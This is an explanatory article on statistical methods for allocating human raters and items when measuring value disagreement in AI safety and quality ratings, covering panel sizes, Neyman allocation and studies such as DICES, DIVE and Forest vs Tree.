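# Adaptive allocation of raters and items for measuring value disagreement

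## Value disagreement and the cost of measuring it

Developers of AI systems pay people to judge what those systems produce, such as whether a chatbot's reply is safe, whether an image is offensive, or which of two answers is better. These people are called raters or annotators, and each thing they judge, such as a prompt, response, conversation or statement, is called an item. Developers use the ratings to train and test models. Raters often disagree, partly because their values differ. Two careful people can understand the same joke about religion equally well and still disagree about whether a chatbot should tell it. Adaptive allocation is a family of methods for measuring this kind of disagreement with fewer ratings. Researchers use the ratings they already have to help choose the next rater or item, rather than deciding in advance who will rate what.

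Most annotation projects use too few raters per item to show value disagreement. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, in *DICES Dataset* (2023), put the usual number at three to five, and a majority vote then often decides the label. If one in five raters holds a minority view, a panel of five random raters has about a one-in-three chance of including nobody who holds it, and the view wins the vote about 6 per cent of the time.

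### Raters, items and the quantities to estimate

The data form a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item. Below, nine invented raters score four prompts for harm, from 0 (none) to 4 (extreme). A dash marks a prompt that the rater never saw.

| Rater | Age group | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Prompt D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 35 | 0 | 2 | – | – |
| 2 | Under 35 | 1 | – | 4 | – |
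| 3 | Under 35 | 0 | – | – | 1 |
| 4 | 35 to 59 | 1 | – | 3 | – |
| 5 | 35 to 59 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 6 | 35 to 59 | 3 | – | – | 2 |
| 7 | 60 and over | 4 | – | – | 0 |
| 8 | 60 and over | 3 | 1 | – | – |
| 9 | 60 and over | 1 | – | 0 | – |

A rater group is a set of raters who share a recorded attribute, which here is an age band but could also be a pattern of past answers. A cell is one group paired with one item. The oldest raters have three ratings in their cell for prompt A and one in their cell for prompt B. Half of this toy table is empty, and real tables are usually emptier.

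An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, and a table like this can be used to estimate several. One is the disagreement distribution of prompt A, meaning the shares of the population that would give it each possible rating. Based on the nine raters, a third would choose 0, a third 1, nobody 2, two-ninths 3 and one-ninth 4. Another is a group's mean rating, which for prompt A is 0.33 for the youngest raters, 1.33 for the middle group and 2.67 for the oldest. A third is the gap between the oldest and youngest groups, which is 2.33 points. Sometimes a researcher only wants to know whether any group dissents from the majority. If a score of 3 or more counts as "harmful", six of the nine raters find prompt A acceptable but two of the three oldest find it harmful, so on this very thin evidence the oldest group dissents.

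A study that estimates one of these quantities well may estimate another badly. Ratings of 2, 2 and 2 have the same mean as ratings of 0, 2 and 4, so distinguishing agreement from disagreement requires the distribution. The distribution for a whole population also depends on the size of each group. For example, if people over 60 make up a fifth of the population, their ratings should carry a fifth of the weight, whatever their share of the ratings in the table. People in the same group also disagree. Rater 6 gave prompt A a 3, while others of the same age gave it 1 and 0. Two age groups can even have the same mean when raters within each are deeply split. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, warn against the ecological fallacy, which is inferring an individual's judgment from their group's average.

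### What a single rating leaves open

Rater 7 gave prompt A a 4 and rater 1 gave it a 0. Their values may differ. But the prompt may also have been ambiguous, or the instructions vague, or one of them may have been tired. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to keep these possibilities apart. They model the rating that rater i gives item j on occasion t as

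Yᵢⱼₜ ~ f(μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ, σᵢⱼₜ).

Here μⱼ is the population's shared reading of the item and δᵢⱼ is the rater's stable departure from it. δᵢⱼ includes value disagreement and other lasting differences of interpretation. The remaining terms are the item's ambiguity (βⱼ), the rater's habits across all items, such as severity or a tendency to miss cues (ρᵢ), and momentary noise (σᵢⱼₜ). The function f turns these terms into a category such as "offensive".

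In the worked example, two raters judge twice whether each of four remarks is offensive. On the first pass they disagree about all four, and the disagreements look identical. The second pass distinguishes some of them. Both raters repeat their answers on "You're being ridiculous" because they have different thresholds for offence. Both change their answers on "Oh, that's just perfect" because the remark is ambiguous without context. On "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard", one rater corrects a mistake and the two then agree. Both raters think sarcasm is offensive, but one reliably fails to notice it in "Whatever you say, boss", so both repeat their answers and the disagreement looks exactly like a conflict of values. Repeating the question cannot reveal this error, so the researcher has to ask the raters to review their own answers.

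Momentary noise can create a substantial amount of apparent disagreement. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) found in *Consistency is Key* that annotators across four language tasks answered inconsistently around 25 per cent of the time when they saw the same items again. If random slips caused that inconsistency on a yes-or-no question, each answer would have about a 15 per cent chance of being wrong, and a group in complete agreement would appear to have about 15 per cent dissent.

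Researchers can check raters' reliability with repeated items and catch items. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators scored the similarity of paired responses on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reversed order. They gave the same score for overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases, and the average shift was a third of a point. The study also included catch items, which detect inattention but do not address ambiguity. These were pairs of identical responses that any attentive person should score 5, and 46 of 48 such judgments were a 5.

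How much disagreement remains after such checks depends on the task. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic comments in context, annotators reviewed and classified their differences. They had first given identical answers on 34 to 82 per cent of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside answers that they accepted as equally right, agreement reached at least 72 per cent on every question, and most of the remaining disagreement was subjective. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right, when often they can. However, *VariErr NLI* (2024), a study of judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, found that real errors are frequently hidden among legitimate differences.

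Experts also disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), a single expert's rating had poor reliability on every factor, and the experts disagreed most on the highest-stakes items. Their differences came from the clinical frameworks they worked in, so more training in the rating guidelines would probably not have removed them.

Even a stable one-point gap between two groups may reflect how they use the scale rather than how much harm they see. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) points out that some raters use only the ends of a scale while others cluster around a few scores. The decomposition also needs a good deal of data. Chew and colleagues caution that its components are hard to separate when there are few raters or repeats.

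### What the ratings cost

Suppose a share p of some group would call an item harmful, and n randomly chosen members of the group rate it. The observed share has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true share. The standard error is largest when the group is evenly split, at 22 percentage points with 5 raters, 10 with 25, and 5 with 100. Halving it takes four times as many ratings. Measuring the gap between two groups equally precisely takes more ratings still, because the variances of the two estimates add up. With 25 raters in each group, the standard error of the gap is 14 points, so a real difference of 20 points could easily be mistaken for chance.

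Aroyo and colleagues built the DICES-350 dataset to study how people differ over chatbot safety. It contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. All 123 raters, all of them in the United States, rated every conversation against 16 safety criteria, producing 43,050 ratings. The median rating took two minutes, so the full set represents roughly 1,400 hours of work. The team then discarded 19 raters for low-quality work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 36,400 ratings.

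The 104 remaining raters are enough to estimate the share of the whole pool who find a conversation unsafe, with a standard error of at most 5 points, but they are too few for reliable estimates within small groups. The pool contained nine White men and only two White millennials, and nine raters give a standard error of up to 17 points on any one conversation.

DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 pairs of a prompt and an AI-generated image, spreads its ratings much more thinly. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) crossed two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities into 30 intersections and recruited 23 to 25 raters from each. Each rater saw about 50 pairs, took 37 minutes on average and earned $22.50. Quality checks left 637 raters and 31,980 responses. Each rater judged only about 5 per cent of the pairs, so each pair received roughly one rating per intersection, which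 can't show how much raters within an intersection disagree. DIVE can therefore support claims about a group across many images, but hardly any about how, say, young Black women and older White men differ over one image. Collecting 25 ratings per intersection for every pair would take 750,000 ratings, or about $340,000 at DIVE's rate of pay, and the gap between two intersections on one image would still have a standard error of up to 14 points.

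The two datasets show differences between groups, though mostly modest ones. In DIVE, the probability that a woman gave a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. It was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters and 0.503 for the youngest compared with the oldest. The differences by gender and ethnicity narrowed when Rastogi and colleagues asked raters how harmful other people would find the image.

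Groups defined by two traits, such as race and age, were often more distinctive than groups defined by one. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) introduced an index that divides agreement within a group by the group's agreement with outsiders, so values above 1 indicate a shared perspective. In DIVE, the index was 1.12 for all Black raters but about 1.4 for those aged 18 to 27. *GRASP* also applied the index to DICES-350, where neither age nor gender mattered alone, but White men scored 1.26 and Asian women 0.54, so Asian women agreed with outsiders more than with one another. Of these results, only the one for White men remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and it is based on nine people.

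The disagreement is also spread unevenly across items. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and looked for images that the group would probably flag and the others would pass. Black, South Asian and Latino raters each had between 24 and 28 such images among the 450 that concerned bias, or about one in eighteen. The team had picked the images partly because earlier raters had split over them, so the proportion may well be lower in ordinary material. If every image gets the same number of ratings, most ratings go to images without this kind of conflict.

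### The adaptive loop

Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that a broad and varied pool of raters could rate items early on, and that the results could then guide a narrower and cheaper collection. An adaptive design repeats this process.

1. Pilot: researchers collect the first ratings by a fixed rule, for instance four raters from every group on every item.
2. Estimate: they compute the estimand from the ratings in hand, together with its uncertainty.
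3. Choose: a rule converts those estimates into the next assignment of raters to items. Neyman allocation, for example, gives each group ratings in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its ratings.
4. Collect: the chosen raters judge the chosen items. Researchers record the probability with which the rule selected each pairing, since they will need it to correct for unequal sampling.
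5. Stop: they return to the second step until the estimate is precise enough or the money runs out.

In the invented table, the youngest raters gave prompt A scores of 0, 1 and 0, and the oldest gave it 4, 3 and 1. A rule that assigns extra raters where scores are more spread out would add more of the oldest raters to prompt A and few of the youngest. This is efficient if the young really do agree, but three similar scores are weak evidence of that, and later rounds may never include enough young raters to reveal a dissenter. Careless answers and ambiguous wording also widen the spread, which alone doesn't distinguish them from a conflict of values. The extra raters may therefore end up on the worst-written prompts unless the pilot includes enough repeats and catch items to identify them.

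## How many ratings each prompt needs

An adaptive rule has to beat a plan fixed in advance. The usual plan collects K ratings on each of N items, or N × K in total. With 250 ratings, it could collect one on each of 250 items or five on each of 50. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) compares these two designs in a simulation. Which is better depends on the estimand. For disagreement, a small K makes the estimates noisy and biases them in a predictable direction.

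### How small panels distort disagreement

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a reply is harmful, and let p be the share of the population that would answer yes. The variance of the answers, p(1 − p), is a natural measure of disagreement, from 0 when everyone agrees to 0.25 when people split evenly. The obvious way to estimate it is to ask K random raters, compute the share p̂ who answer yes, and plug that share into the formula. But the average value of p̂² is p² + p(1 − p)/K, so the plug-in estimate averages

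E[p̂(1 − p̂)] = p − p² − p(1 − p)/K = p(1 − p)(K − 1)/K.

With one rating per prompt (K = 1), there is no disagreement to measure, so the estimate is 0 for every prompt. On average, the estimate is half of the true variance with two raters, two-thirds with three, 80 per cent with five and 95 per cent with twenty. The same prompts will therefore look about a third more divided with ten ratings each than with three.

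Multiplying the estimate by K/(K − 1) removes this bias but not the noise. If 20 per cent of people find a prompt harmful, the true variance is 0.16. Three raters will all agree 52 per cent of the time, which gives a corrected estimate of 0. Otherwise the estimate will be 0.33. Neither value is close to 0.16, but the errors cancel over thousands of prompts. Two or three ratings per prompt are therefore enough to measure the overall level of disagreement in a collection, but identifying which prompts are contested requires many more.

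With the gap between two groups, the error runs the other way. If the groups' true shares are p₁ and p₂ and each supplies K raters, then

E[(p̂₁ − p̂₂)²] = (p₁ − p₂)² + p₁(1 − p₁)/K + p₂(1 − p₂)/K.

The last two terms are sampling noise, and they are positive unless both groups are unanimous. If two groups are each split 50–50, they do not differ, but five raters from each will typically show a gap of about 32 percentage points. Small panels therefore understate disagreement within groups and overstate it between them.

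A researcher can correct for the noise by estimating it, dividing each group's corrected variance by K, and subtracting it from the squared gap. In the invented ratings of prompt A, the oldest and youngest groups differ by 2.33 points, a squared gap of 5.44. Subtracting the estimated noise of 0.89 leaves 4.56, or a gap of about 2.1 points. The corrected figure can be negative for a single item, so it is most useful as an average over many items. Without the correction, a rule that sends new ratings wherever the observed gap is largest will often send them to items where the gap is due to chance.

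### Why rankings need one rating per item

Suppose the estimand is a system's average score over all the items it might face. If every rating comes from a different person, the variance of the estimated average is

σ²ᵢₜₑₘₛ/N + σ²ᵣₐₜᵢₙgₛ/(NK),

where the first σ² measures how much the items' true scores vary and the second measures how much ratings of the same item vary. For a fixed budget B = NK, this equals (Kσ²ᵢₜₑₘₛ + σ²ᵣₐₜᵢₙgₛ)/B, which can only grow as K grows. A second rating of an old item costs as much as a first rating of a new one and adds less information about the whole collection. The best K is 1.

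*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in machine translation. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 13 to 15 systems on 181 documents, with three translators rating each document. The researchers simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, and computed how often a repeat study would preserve the direction of every significant difference between systems in the first. In both language pairs studied, rating n documents once gave a more stable ranking than rating half as many twice.

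Having the same translator judge every system's version of a document also helped, since a harsh rater then marks all the systems down together. In one language pair this roughly doubled the stability of the ranking. The raters were experts used to the task. With three ratings per document, the team could only compare using one rating with using two. Riley and colleagues warn that the balance of noise may differ in other tasks.

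### Why distributions need many

One rating per item gives no information about how people differ over that item. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) looked for the best split between the number of items (N) and the number of ratings per item (K) when systems are compared against the whole distribution of human answers. For each simulated item, they drew a set of true answer shares from a model fitted to real ratings. They generated both the human ratings and system A's outputs from those shares. System B's outputs came from the same shares blended with random noise, which made up 30 per cent of the blend in the main results. System A is therefore better by construction, and a good design should detect this.

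They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and values of K from 1 to 500, using the same K for the humans and each system. For every budget they computed a p-value, the probability of a difference that large if the two systems were equally good. Their metrics included accuracy, which is the proportion of items on which a system's most common answer matches the raters' most common answer, and total variation, which adds up the differences between the system's and the raters' shares for each possible answer. The table gives the smallest budget that brought the p-value to 0.05 or below, and the K that gave the lowest p-value at that budget. The last column is the total-variation budget divided by its best K.

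| Ratings the simulation imitates | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: best K | Total variation: budget | Total variation: best K | Items left for total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (social media comments) | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 | about 8 |
| DICES (chatbot safety) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 | about 6 |
| D3code (offensiveness, 21 countries) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 | about 7 |
| Job tweets, question with 5 answers | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 | about 6 |
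| Job tweets, question with 12 answers | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 | 1 |

One or two ratings per item usually worked best for accuracy, while 40 or more always worked best for total variation. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Google's summary of the work, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual three to five raters are often too few and that reliable results often require more than ten. They also conclude that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough.

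Further runs show why larger panels do not help when the metric is accuracy. With 2,500 ratings from the Toxicity simulation and 20 per cent noise, A had the higher accuracy in 86 per cent of runs at K = 1, 70 per cent at K = 5 and 41 per cent at K = 100. A large panel nearly always identifies the most common answer correctly, and the noise in B seldom changes which answer that is. B's accuracy therefore approaches A's as K rises from 1 to 100, while the number of items falls from 2,500 to 25. On total variation, A scored better in 86 per cent of runs at K = 1, about 77 per cent at K between 5 and 25, and 87 per cent at K = 250. The panel sizes in common use were among the worst choices in these runs.

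The last column of the table is a reason to treat the exact numbers with caution. Simulated items are interchangeable draws from one distribution, so eight of them can represent the rest, but eight real comments could hardly represent the 107,620 in the Toxicity dataset. In the model fitted to the 12-answer question, every tweet has nearly the same distribution of answers, so the best design could use its whole budget on one tweet. The best K also depends on the criterion. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the lowest p-value, the best K for total variation fell to between 5 and 7 for Toxicity, DICES and D3code. They could not afford to test the designs on newly collected ratings. *Forest vs Tree* is good evidence that distributions need larger panels than majority votes do, but it is weak evidence for any particular panel size.

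A total of 1,000 ratings is not enough for every comparison. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) ran similar simulations with graded ratings. They compared systems by mean absolute error, the average distance between a system's mean score and the raters' mean score. Even with 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings, to get a significant result. The two studies degraded the worse system in different ways, so their totals are not directly comparable. Homan and colleagues also found that it takes more ratings to separate two systems when they are more alike.

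They explain why the measure matters by comparing mean absolute error with a count of "wins", the items on which A's error is smaller than B's. If the errors are 0.10 and 0.12, A wins. If a new panel changes A's error to 0.11, A still wins, so steadier scores for each item would add little, and adding items helps more. Mean absolute error uses the size of every error, so any fluctuation in a panel's ratings affects the result, and larger panels reduce those fluctuations.

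### When the same raters judge many items

Both sets of simulations treat the ratings of one item as unrelated to the ratings of any other, but in practice a severe rater is severe across items. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) replaced the fitted distributions with repeated draws from real ratings, so they could track each rater. For DICES, in which every rater judged every conversation, they compared using the same panel of K raters for all items with drawing a new panel for each item, as though raters had no lasting habits.

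Keeping the same panel of raters, rather than using new panels, raised the p-values. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy rose from 0.019 to 0.045. For a distribution measure similar to total variation, the best number of ratings per item (K) at a budget of 1,000 ratings rose from 40 to 100, the largest value tested. In the Toxicity data, where the same few people had rated comments in batches of 20, keeping each batch together with its raters increased the budget needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500 ratings. The budget needed for the distribution measure doubled to 1,000, and its best K rose from 9 to 20. Studies that ignore who gave which rating therefore tend to overstate the certainty of their results.

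The arithmetic for an average score shows where the extra cost comes from. If the same K raters judge all N items, the variance of the average is

σ²ᵢₜₑₘₛ/N + σ²ᵣₐₜₑᵣₛ/K + σ²ᵣₑₛₜ/(NK),

where σ²ᵣₐₜₑᵣₛ measures how much raters differ in severity. Adding items does nothing to reduce the middle term. For a budget B, the best K is √B × σᵣₐₜₑᵣₛ/σᵢₜₑₘₛ. If severity varies half as much as the items do, 1,000 ratings are best spent on 16 raters and about 63 items, and 10,000 on 50 raters and 200 items.

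Part of the benefit of a larger K comes from having more people take part, which a design can also achieve by giving different items to different raters. The Toxicity results fit this explanation, since new batches there bring new raters and the accuracy metric worked best with one rating per comment.

### What an extra rating adds to an item

The trade-off is different for someone who already has a set of prompts and wants to know when to stop collecting ratings. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) used 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people according to whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. He trained language models to predict the distribution of labels, using labels from 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or all 100 annotators per pair, and compared them with a baseline model trained only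 on majority votes.

Kohli measured the mismatch between predicted and actual distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and found that three annotators gave 81 per cent of the improvement that 100 gave, while ten gave 91 per cent. Progress was slower on a second measure, the correlation across items between the entropy of the model's predictions and the entropy of the human labels. Entropy, like variance, is 0 for a unanimous item and largest for an evenly split one, so the correlation is high when the model is most uncertain about the items that divide people most. On this measure three annotators gave 51 per cent of the improvement, ten gave 74 per cent, twenty 89 per cent and fifty 98 per cent. In an exploratory test on chatbot safety ratings, three annotators gave 90 per cent of the improvement on the first measure and 62 per cent on the second.

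The difference arises because the divergence depends mostly on the share of the most common answer, which a few people can estimate fairly well. Entropy also depends on the shares of minority views, which a small panel tends to miss. Even without a model, the entropy of three annotators' labels had a correlation of only 0.44 across items with the entropy of all 100 annotators' labels. The correlation was 0.74 with ten annotators and 0.85 with twenty.

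Kohli reduced some of the shortfall without collecting more ratings by adding a small imaginary count to every possible answer, so that an answer nobody in the panel gave does not get a share of zero. With ten annotators, this achieved 99 per cent of the possible improvement in divergence but only 87 per cent of the improvement in the entropy measure. The thresholds come mainly from one task with three possible answers, and other tasks may need more or fewer annotators. Kohli kept the set of items fixed, so the experiment cannot show whether the money would have been better spent on more items.

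### Giving contested prompts more ratings

All of these designs collect the same number of ratings for every prompt, although raters hardly disagree on many of them. For a fixed total number of ratings, the total squared error in the estimates of p is smallest when each prompt receives ratings in proportion to √(p(1 − p)). This is Neyman allocation with equally weighted prompts in place of groups.

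Suppose that 2 per cent of people dissent on nine prompts in ten, and that the tenth divides people evenly. With an average budget of ten ratings per prompt, the best plan collects about 8 for each settled prompt and 28 for each divided one. Dividing ratings in this proportion gives the same overall precision as rating every prompt equally often, but with 27 per cent fewer ratings. That is the most that this kind of rule can save in the example, because the calculation assumes that the researcher already knows the share of people who dissent on each prompt and doesn't have to guess it.

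One way to guess how many ratings a prompt needs is to look at its first few ratings. But a rule that stops after three matching answers would stop collecting ratings on about half of the prompts on which a fifth of people dissent, and stopping early in this way also biases the estimates. The other way is to predict disagreement before anyone has rated the prompt.

Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé (2023), in *Which Examples Should be Multiply Annotated?*, used predictions of this kind in active learning, which means choosing the examples to label so that a model can learn from fewer labels. They concentrate labels on the examples where the model's entropy differs most from the annotators' entropy, which they have to estimate because the labels do not exist yet. Standard active learning picks the examples about which the model is most uncertain, which is a poor guide when people disagree. If half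 of all readers find a post hateful, a model that gives it a 50 per cent chance of being hateful is correct, and further labels will improve it little. Across several datasets, Baumler and colleagues' method needed at least 24 per cent fewer annotations on average.

In *ACTOR*, Wang and Plank (2023) chose annotators as well as items. Their model has a shared core and a separate output for each annotator, so it can predict how each person would label a post. They tested several rules for choosing which labels to collect next on two hate speech datasets, one with six annotators and one with 18. The rule they recommend adds up the predictions for all the annotators and picks the posts for which the combined prediction is most uncertain. In preliminary tests, getting labels from every available annotator on fewer posts generally worked better than getting one label from a random annotator on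 more posts.

Performance levelled off after the model had seen about 30 per cent of the annotations. With one selection rule, the model's score for predicting the majority label was 52.3 at that point, compared with 55.8 after training on all the annotations. Not all of the 70 per cent reduction in annotations can be credited to the selection rule. In the larger dataset, the rules, which included random choice, showed no obvious difference in predicting majority labels. In the smaller one, random choice was slightly better than the recommended rule at predicting how much annotators would disagree about a post. The experiment also reused existing labels, whereas a live project would need the same annotators to stay available from round to round.

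Baumler et al. and Wang and Plank both aimed to train a good classifier with few labels. A classifier pools what it learns from similar prompts, so it can stop improving while the estimates for individual prompts are still poor. The reductions in labeling from these two studies therefore don't carry over directly to measuring disagreement.

### Predicting disagreement from the text

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, trained models to predict how much ratings of a text would vary, using only the text. Their three datasets covered offensive language, hate speech and toxicity. Some models predicted the variance directly, while others predicted the share of raters who would choose each score and calculated the variance from that. The two methods worked about equally well.

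The rank correlation between predicted and observed variance was about 0.3 for toxicity, between 0.34 and 0.39 for offensive language, and between 0.42 and 0.45 for hate speech. These correlations are moderate, but the observed variance is itself a noisy estimate, based on only four or five ratings per item in the first two datasets and about 11 in the hate speech data, where the correlation was highest. Kohli's results give a rough idea of how much this noise limits the correlation. If the entropy of three people's labels has a correlation of 0.44 with the entropy of 100 people's labels, then even a perfect prediction of the 100-person entropy would reach only 0.44 when tested against three labels per item. The models probably predict real disagreement somewhat better than their scores suggest.

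Variance cannot separate a broad spread of opinion from two opposed camps. For that purpose Zhang and Çöltekin propose an Opposition Index. They divide the rating scale into a low, a middle and a high part and compute

Opposition Index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid),

where each P is the share of ratings in that part. The index is 0 if nobody uses one of the two ends, and 1 if half of the raters are at each end with nobody in between. On a scale from 0 to 4, scores of 0 and 1 count as low and scores of 3 and 4 as high. Ratings spread evenly over all five scores have a variance of 2 and an index of 0.64. If half of the raters choose 1 and the other half choose 3, the variance is only 1 but the index is 1. Prompt A in the invented table has six low ratings, three high ones and none in the middle, which gives 0.67. The index ignores how far apart the camps are, so a split between 1 and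 3 counts the same as a split between 0 and 4.

The models could distinguish items with no opposition from those with a moderate amount, but they often underestimated opposition in the most divided items, predicting around 0.4 when the observed index was close to 1. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest that such items are too rare in the training data, that a few careless ratings can inflate the index, and that some opposition comes from the raters' ideology or experience, which the text contains no information about.

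Small panels probably explain much of the shortfall. If the population splits 80 to 20 between the two ends of the scale, the true index is 0.4, but four random raters will split two against two about 15 per cent of the time, giving the item a score of 1. An evenly divided item scores 1 38 per cent of the time. If 80–20 items are three times as common as evenly divided ones, they make up most of the items that score 1, and 0.4 is the right prediction for those 80–20 items.

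Because the predictions are compressed, a rule that reserves extra ratings for prompts with a predicted index above 0.5 would miss many of the most divided prompts. It is safer to use the predictions to set aside prompts that look settled, and then use early ratings to separate the moderately contested prompts from the strongly contested ones.

Large language models can make the same kind of prediction without special training. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models what proportion of annotators would apply a label to a text. The tasks were hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies. In more than 90 per cent of comparisons, asking for the proportion directly predicted disagreement better than asking for the most likely label ten times and counting the answers.

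They also tested models trained to reason on problems with a single checkable answer. On a random sample of items, these models were slightly better than conventional models at matching the human proportions. On items where at least a third of annotators were in the minority, they were better in only 18 per cent of comparisons. Five worked examples in the prompt usually helped with hate speech, but for chatbot preferences they never brought the predicted proportions closer to the human ones. The models were current in early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The results still suggest checking a model's predictions on heavily contested items separately, since a good average can hide poor predictions on those items. When disagreement comes from raters' convictions, extra ratings will reveal it only if they come from people with different convictions, so the choice of rater group matters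 as much as the number of ratings.

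## Dividing ratings among rater groups

Suppose a developer can pay for 200 ratings and wants to know how often people flag a certain type of prompt as harmful. Group A makes up 90 per cent of the population and flags 10 per cent of the prompts. Group B makes up the other 10 per cent and flags 50 per cent. The overall rate is therefore 14 per cent, and the gap between the groups is 40 percentage points. To keep the arithmetic simple, each rating comes from a different person judging a randomly chosen prompt. A real developer would not know these rates in advance, so an adaptive rule tries to approach the allocation that would be best if they were known.

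### Neyman allocation

The obvious plan is proportional allocation, which takes 180 ratings from group A and 20 from group B. The developer then estimates the population's rate by giving group A's observed rate a weight of 0.9 and group B's a weight of 0.1. In general, let Wₕ be group h's share of the population, σₕ the standard deviation of its ratings and nₕ the number of ratings it supplies. The variance of the estimate is

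Σₕ Wₕ²σₕ²/nₕ,

and one more rating from group h reduces it by

Wₕ²σₕ²/[nₕ(nₕ + 1)].

Here σ, or √(p(1 − p)), is 0.3 for group A and 0.5 for group B. Under proportional allocation, one more rating from group B would reduce the variance 2.7 times as much as one more from group A, so it pays to take some ratings away from A and give them to B. This stops paying when the two reductions are equal. Since n(n + 1) is close to n² once n is more than a few, that happens when each group's ratings are in proportion to its size times its standard deviation:

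nₕ = n × Wₕσₕ/Σⱼ Wⱼσⱼ.

This is Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman described in 1934. The products here are 0.27 and 0.05, so group B gets 31 of the 200 ratings. The formula rarely gives whole numbers, but *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) shows that there is an exact solution in whole numbers. The procedure starts with one rating per group and keeps adding a rating wherever it reduces the variance most. The United States uses the same procedure to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states.

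Ratings from some groups cost more, perhaps because their members are hard to recruit. If a rating from group h costs cₕ, the developer should equalise the variance reduction from each extra dollar across groups, which makes nₕ proportional to Wₕσₕ/√cₕ. If group B's ratings cost four times as much as group A's, a budget that would buy 200 ratings from group A is best spent on about 146 ratings from A and 14 from B.

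### How the estimand changes the allocation

All of this assumes that the developer wants the population's average. If the goal is to estimate the gap between the groups, population shares no longer matter. The variance of the estimated gap is σ²_A/n_A + σ²_B/n_B, and the best plan divides the ratings in proportion to σ, which gives group B 125. If the goal is to estimate both groups' averages with equal precision, the two variances σ²/n must be equal, so the ratings are divided in proportion to σ² and group B gets about 147. The table shows the standard errors in percentage points, with an even split for comparison.

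| Plan | Ratings from A | Ratings from B | Error of population rate | Error of gap | Error of less precise group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 180 | 20 | 2.3 | 11.4 | 11.2 |
| Neyman, for the population rate | 169 | 31 | 2.3 | 9.3 | 9.0 |
| Even split | 100 | 100 | 2.7 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Best for the gap | 75 | 125 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Both groups equally precise | 53 | 147 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 4.1 |

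The people and the budget are the same in every row, but group B supplies from 20 to 147 ratings, depending on what is being estimated. A developer who uses the proportional plan and later wants to study the gap will have an estimate with a margin of error of about 22 points either way. Matching the precision of the 125-rating plan with proportional sampling would take about 810 ratings in total. However, the plan that is best for estimating the gap nearly doubles the variance of the estimated population rate.

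*An active learning framework for multi-group mean estimation* (Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub, 2025) puts such aims on one scale. It combines the variances of the group means with a p-norm, which raises each variance to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. With p = 1, the norm is the sum of the variances, which for two groups is the variance of the gap. As p grows, the largest variance counts for more, until at p = ∞ only the worst-estimated group matters. The best allocation gives each group ratings in proportion to its σ raised to the power 2p/(p + 1), so the exponent rises from 1 for the gap to 2 for the worst-estimated group. With p = 2, group B would get 133 ratings.

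If a study compares each of four groups with the same reference group, and ratings vary equally within all five groups, the reference group should supply twice as many ratings as each of the others, because its ratings count in all four comparisons.

### How much there is to learn

Most of the improvement in the table comes from choosing the right objective, which requires no data. Switching from proportional sampling to an even split cuts the variance of the gap by 74 per cent. Learning the standard deviations and then switching to the 125-rating plan cuts it by only another 6 per cent. For the population rate, Neyman allocation gives a variance 3 per cent lower than proportional allocation, which saves about seven ratings in 200.

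Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, gives the limit on how much an unequal division of ratings can improve a comparison of two groups. An equal division raises the variance above the lowest possible by a proportion (σ₁ − σ₀)²/(σ₁ + σ₀)², where σ₁ and σ₀ are the groups' standard deviations. The increase is 4 per cent if one standard deviation is one and a half times the other and 11 per cent if it is twice the other. With yes-or-no ratings, a twofold difference arises, for example, when one group is evenly split and 7 per cent of the other disagree with the rest. Compared with an equal division, knowing both standard deviations exactly can at most halve the variance, and only when one group is unanimous.

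Dividing ratings unevenly can save more ratings in estimating a population average when a small group accounts for most of the disagreement. If group A, which makes up 90 per cent of the population, never flagged anything, putting nearly all the ratings into group B would reduce the variance tenfold compared with proportional allocation. But an adaptive rule could only reach that allocation by treating group A as unanimous on the basis of a few ratings.

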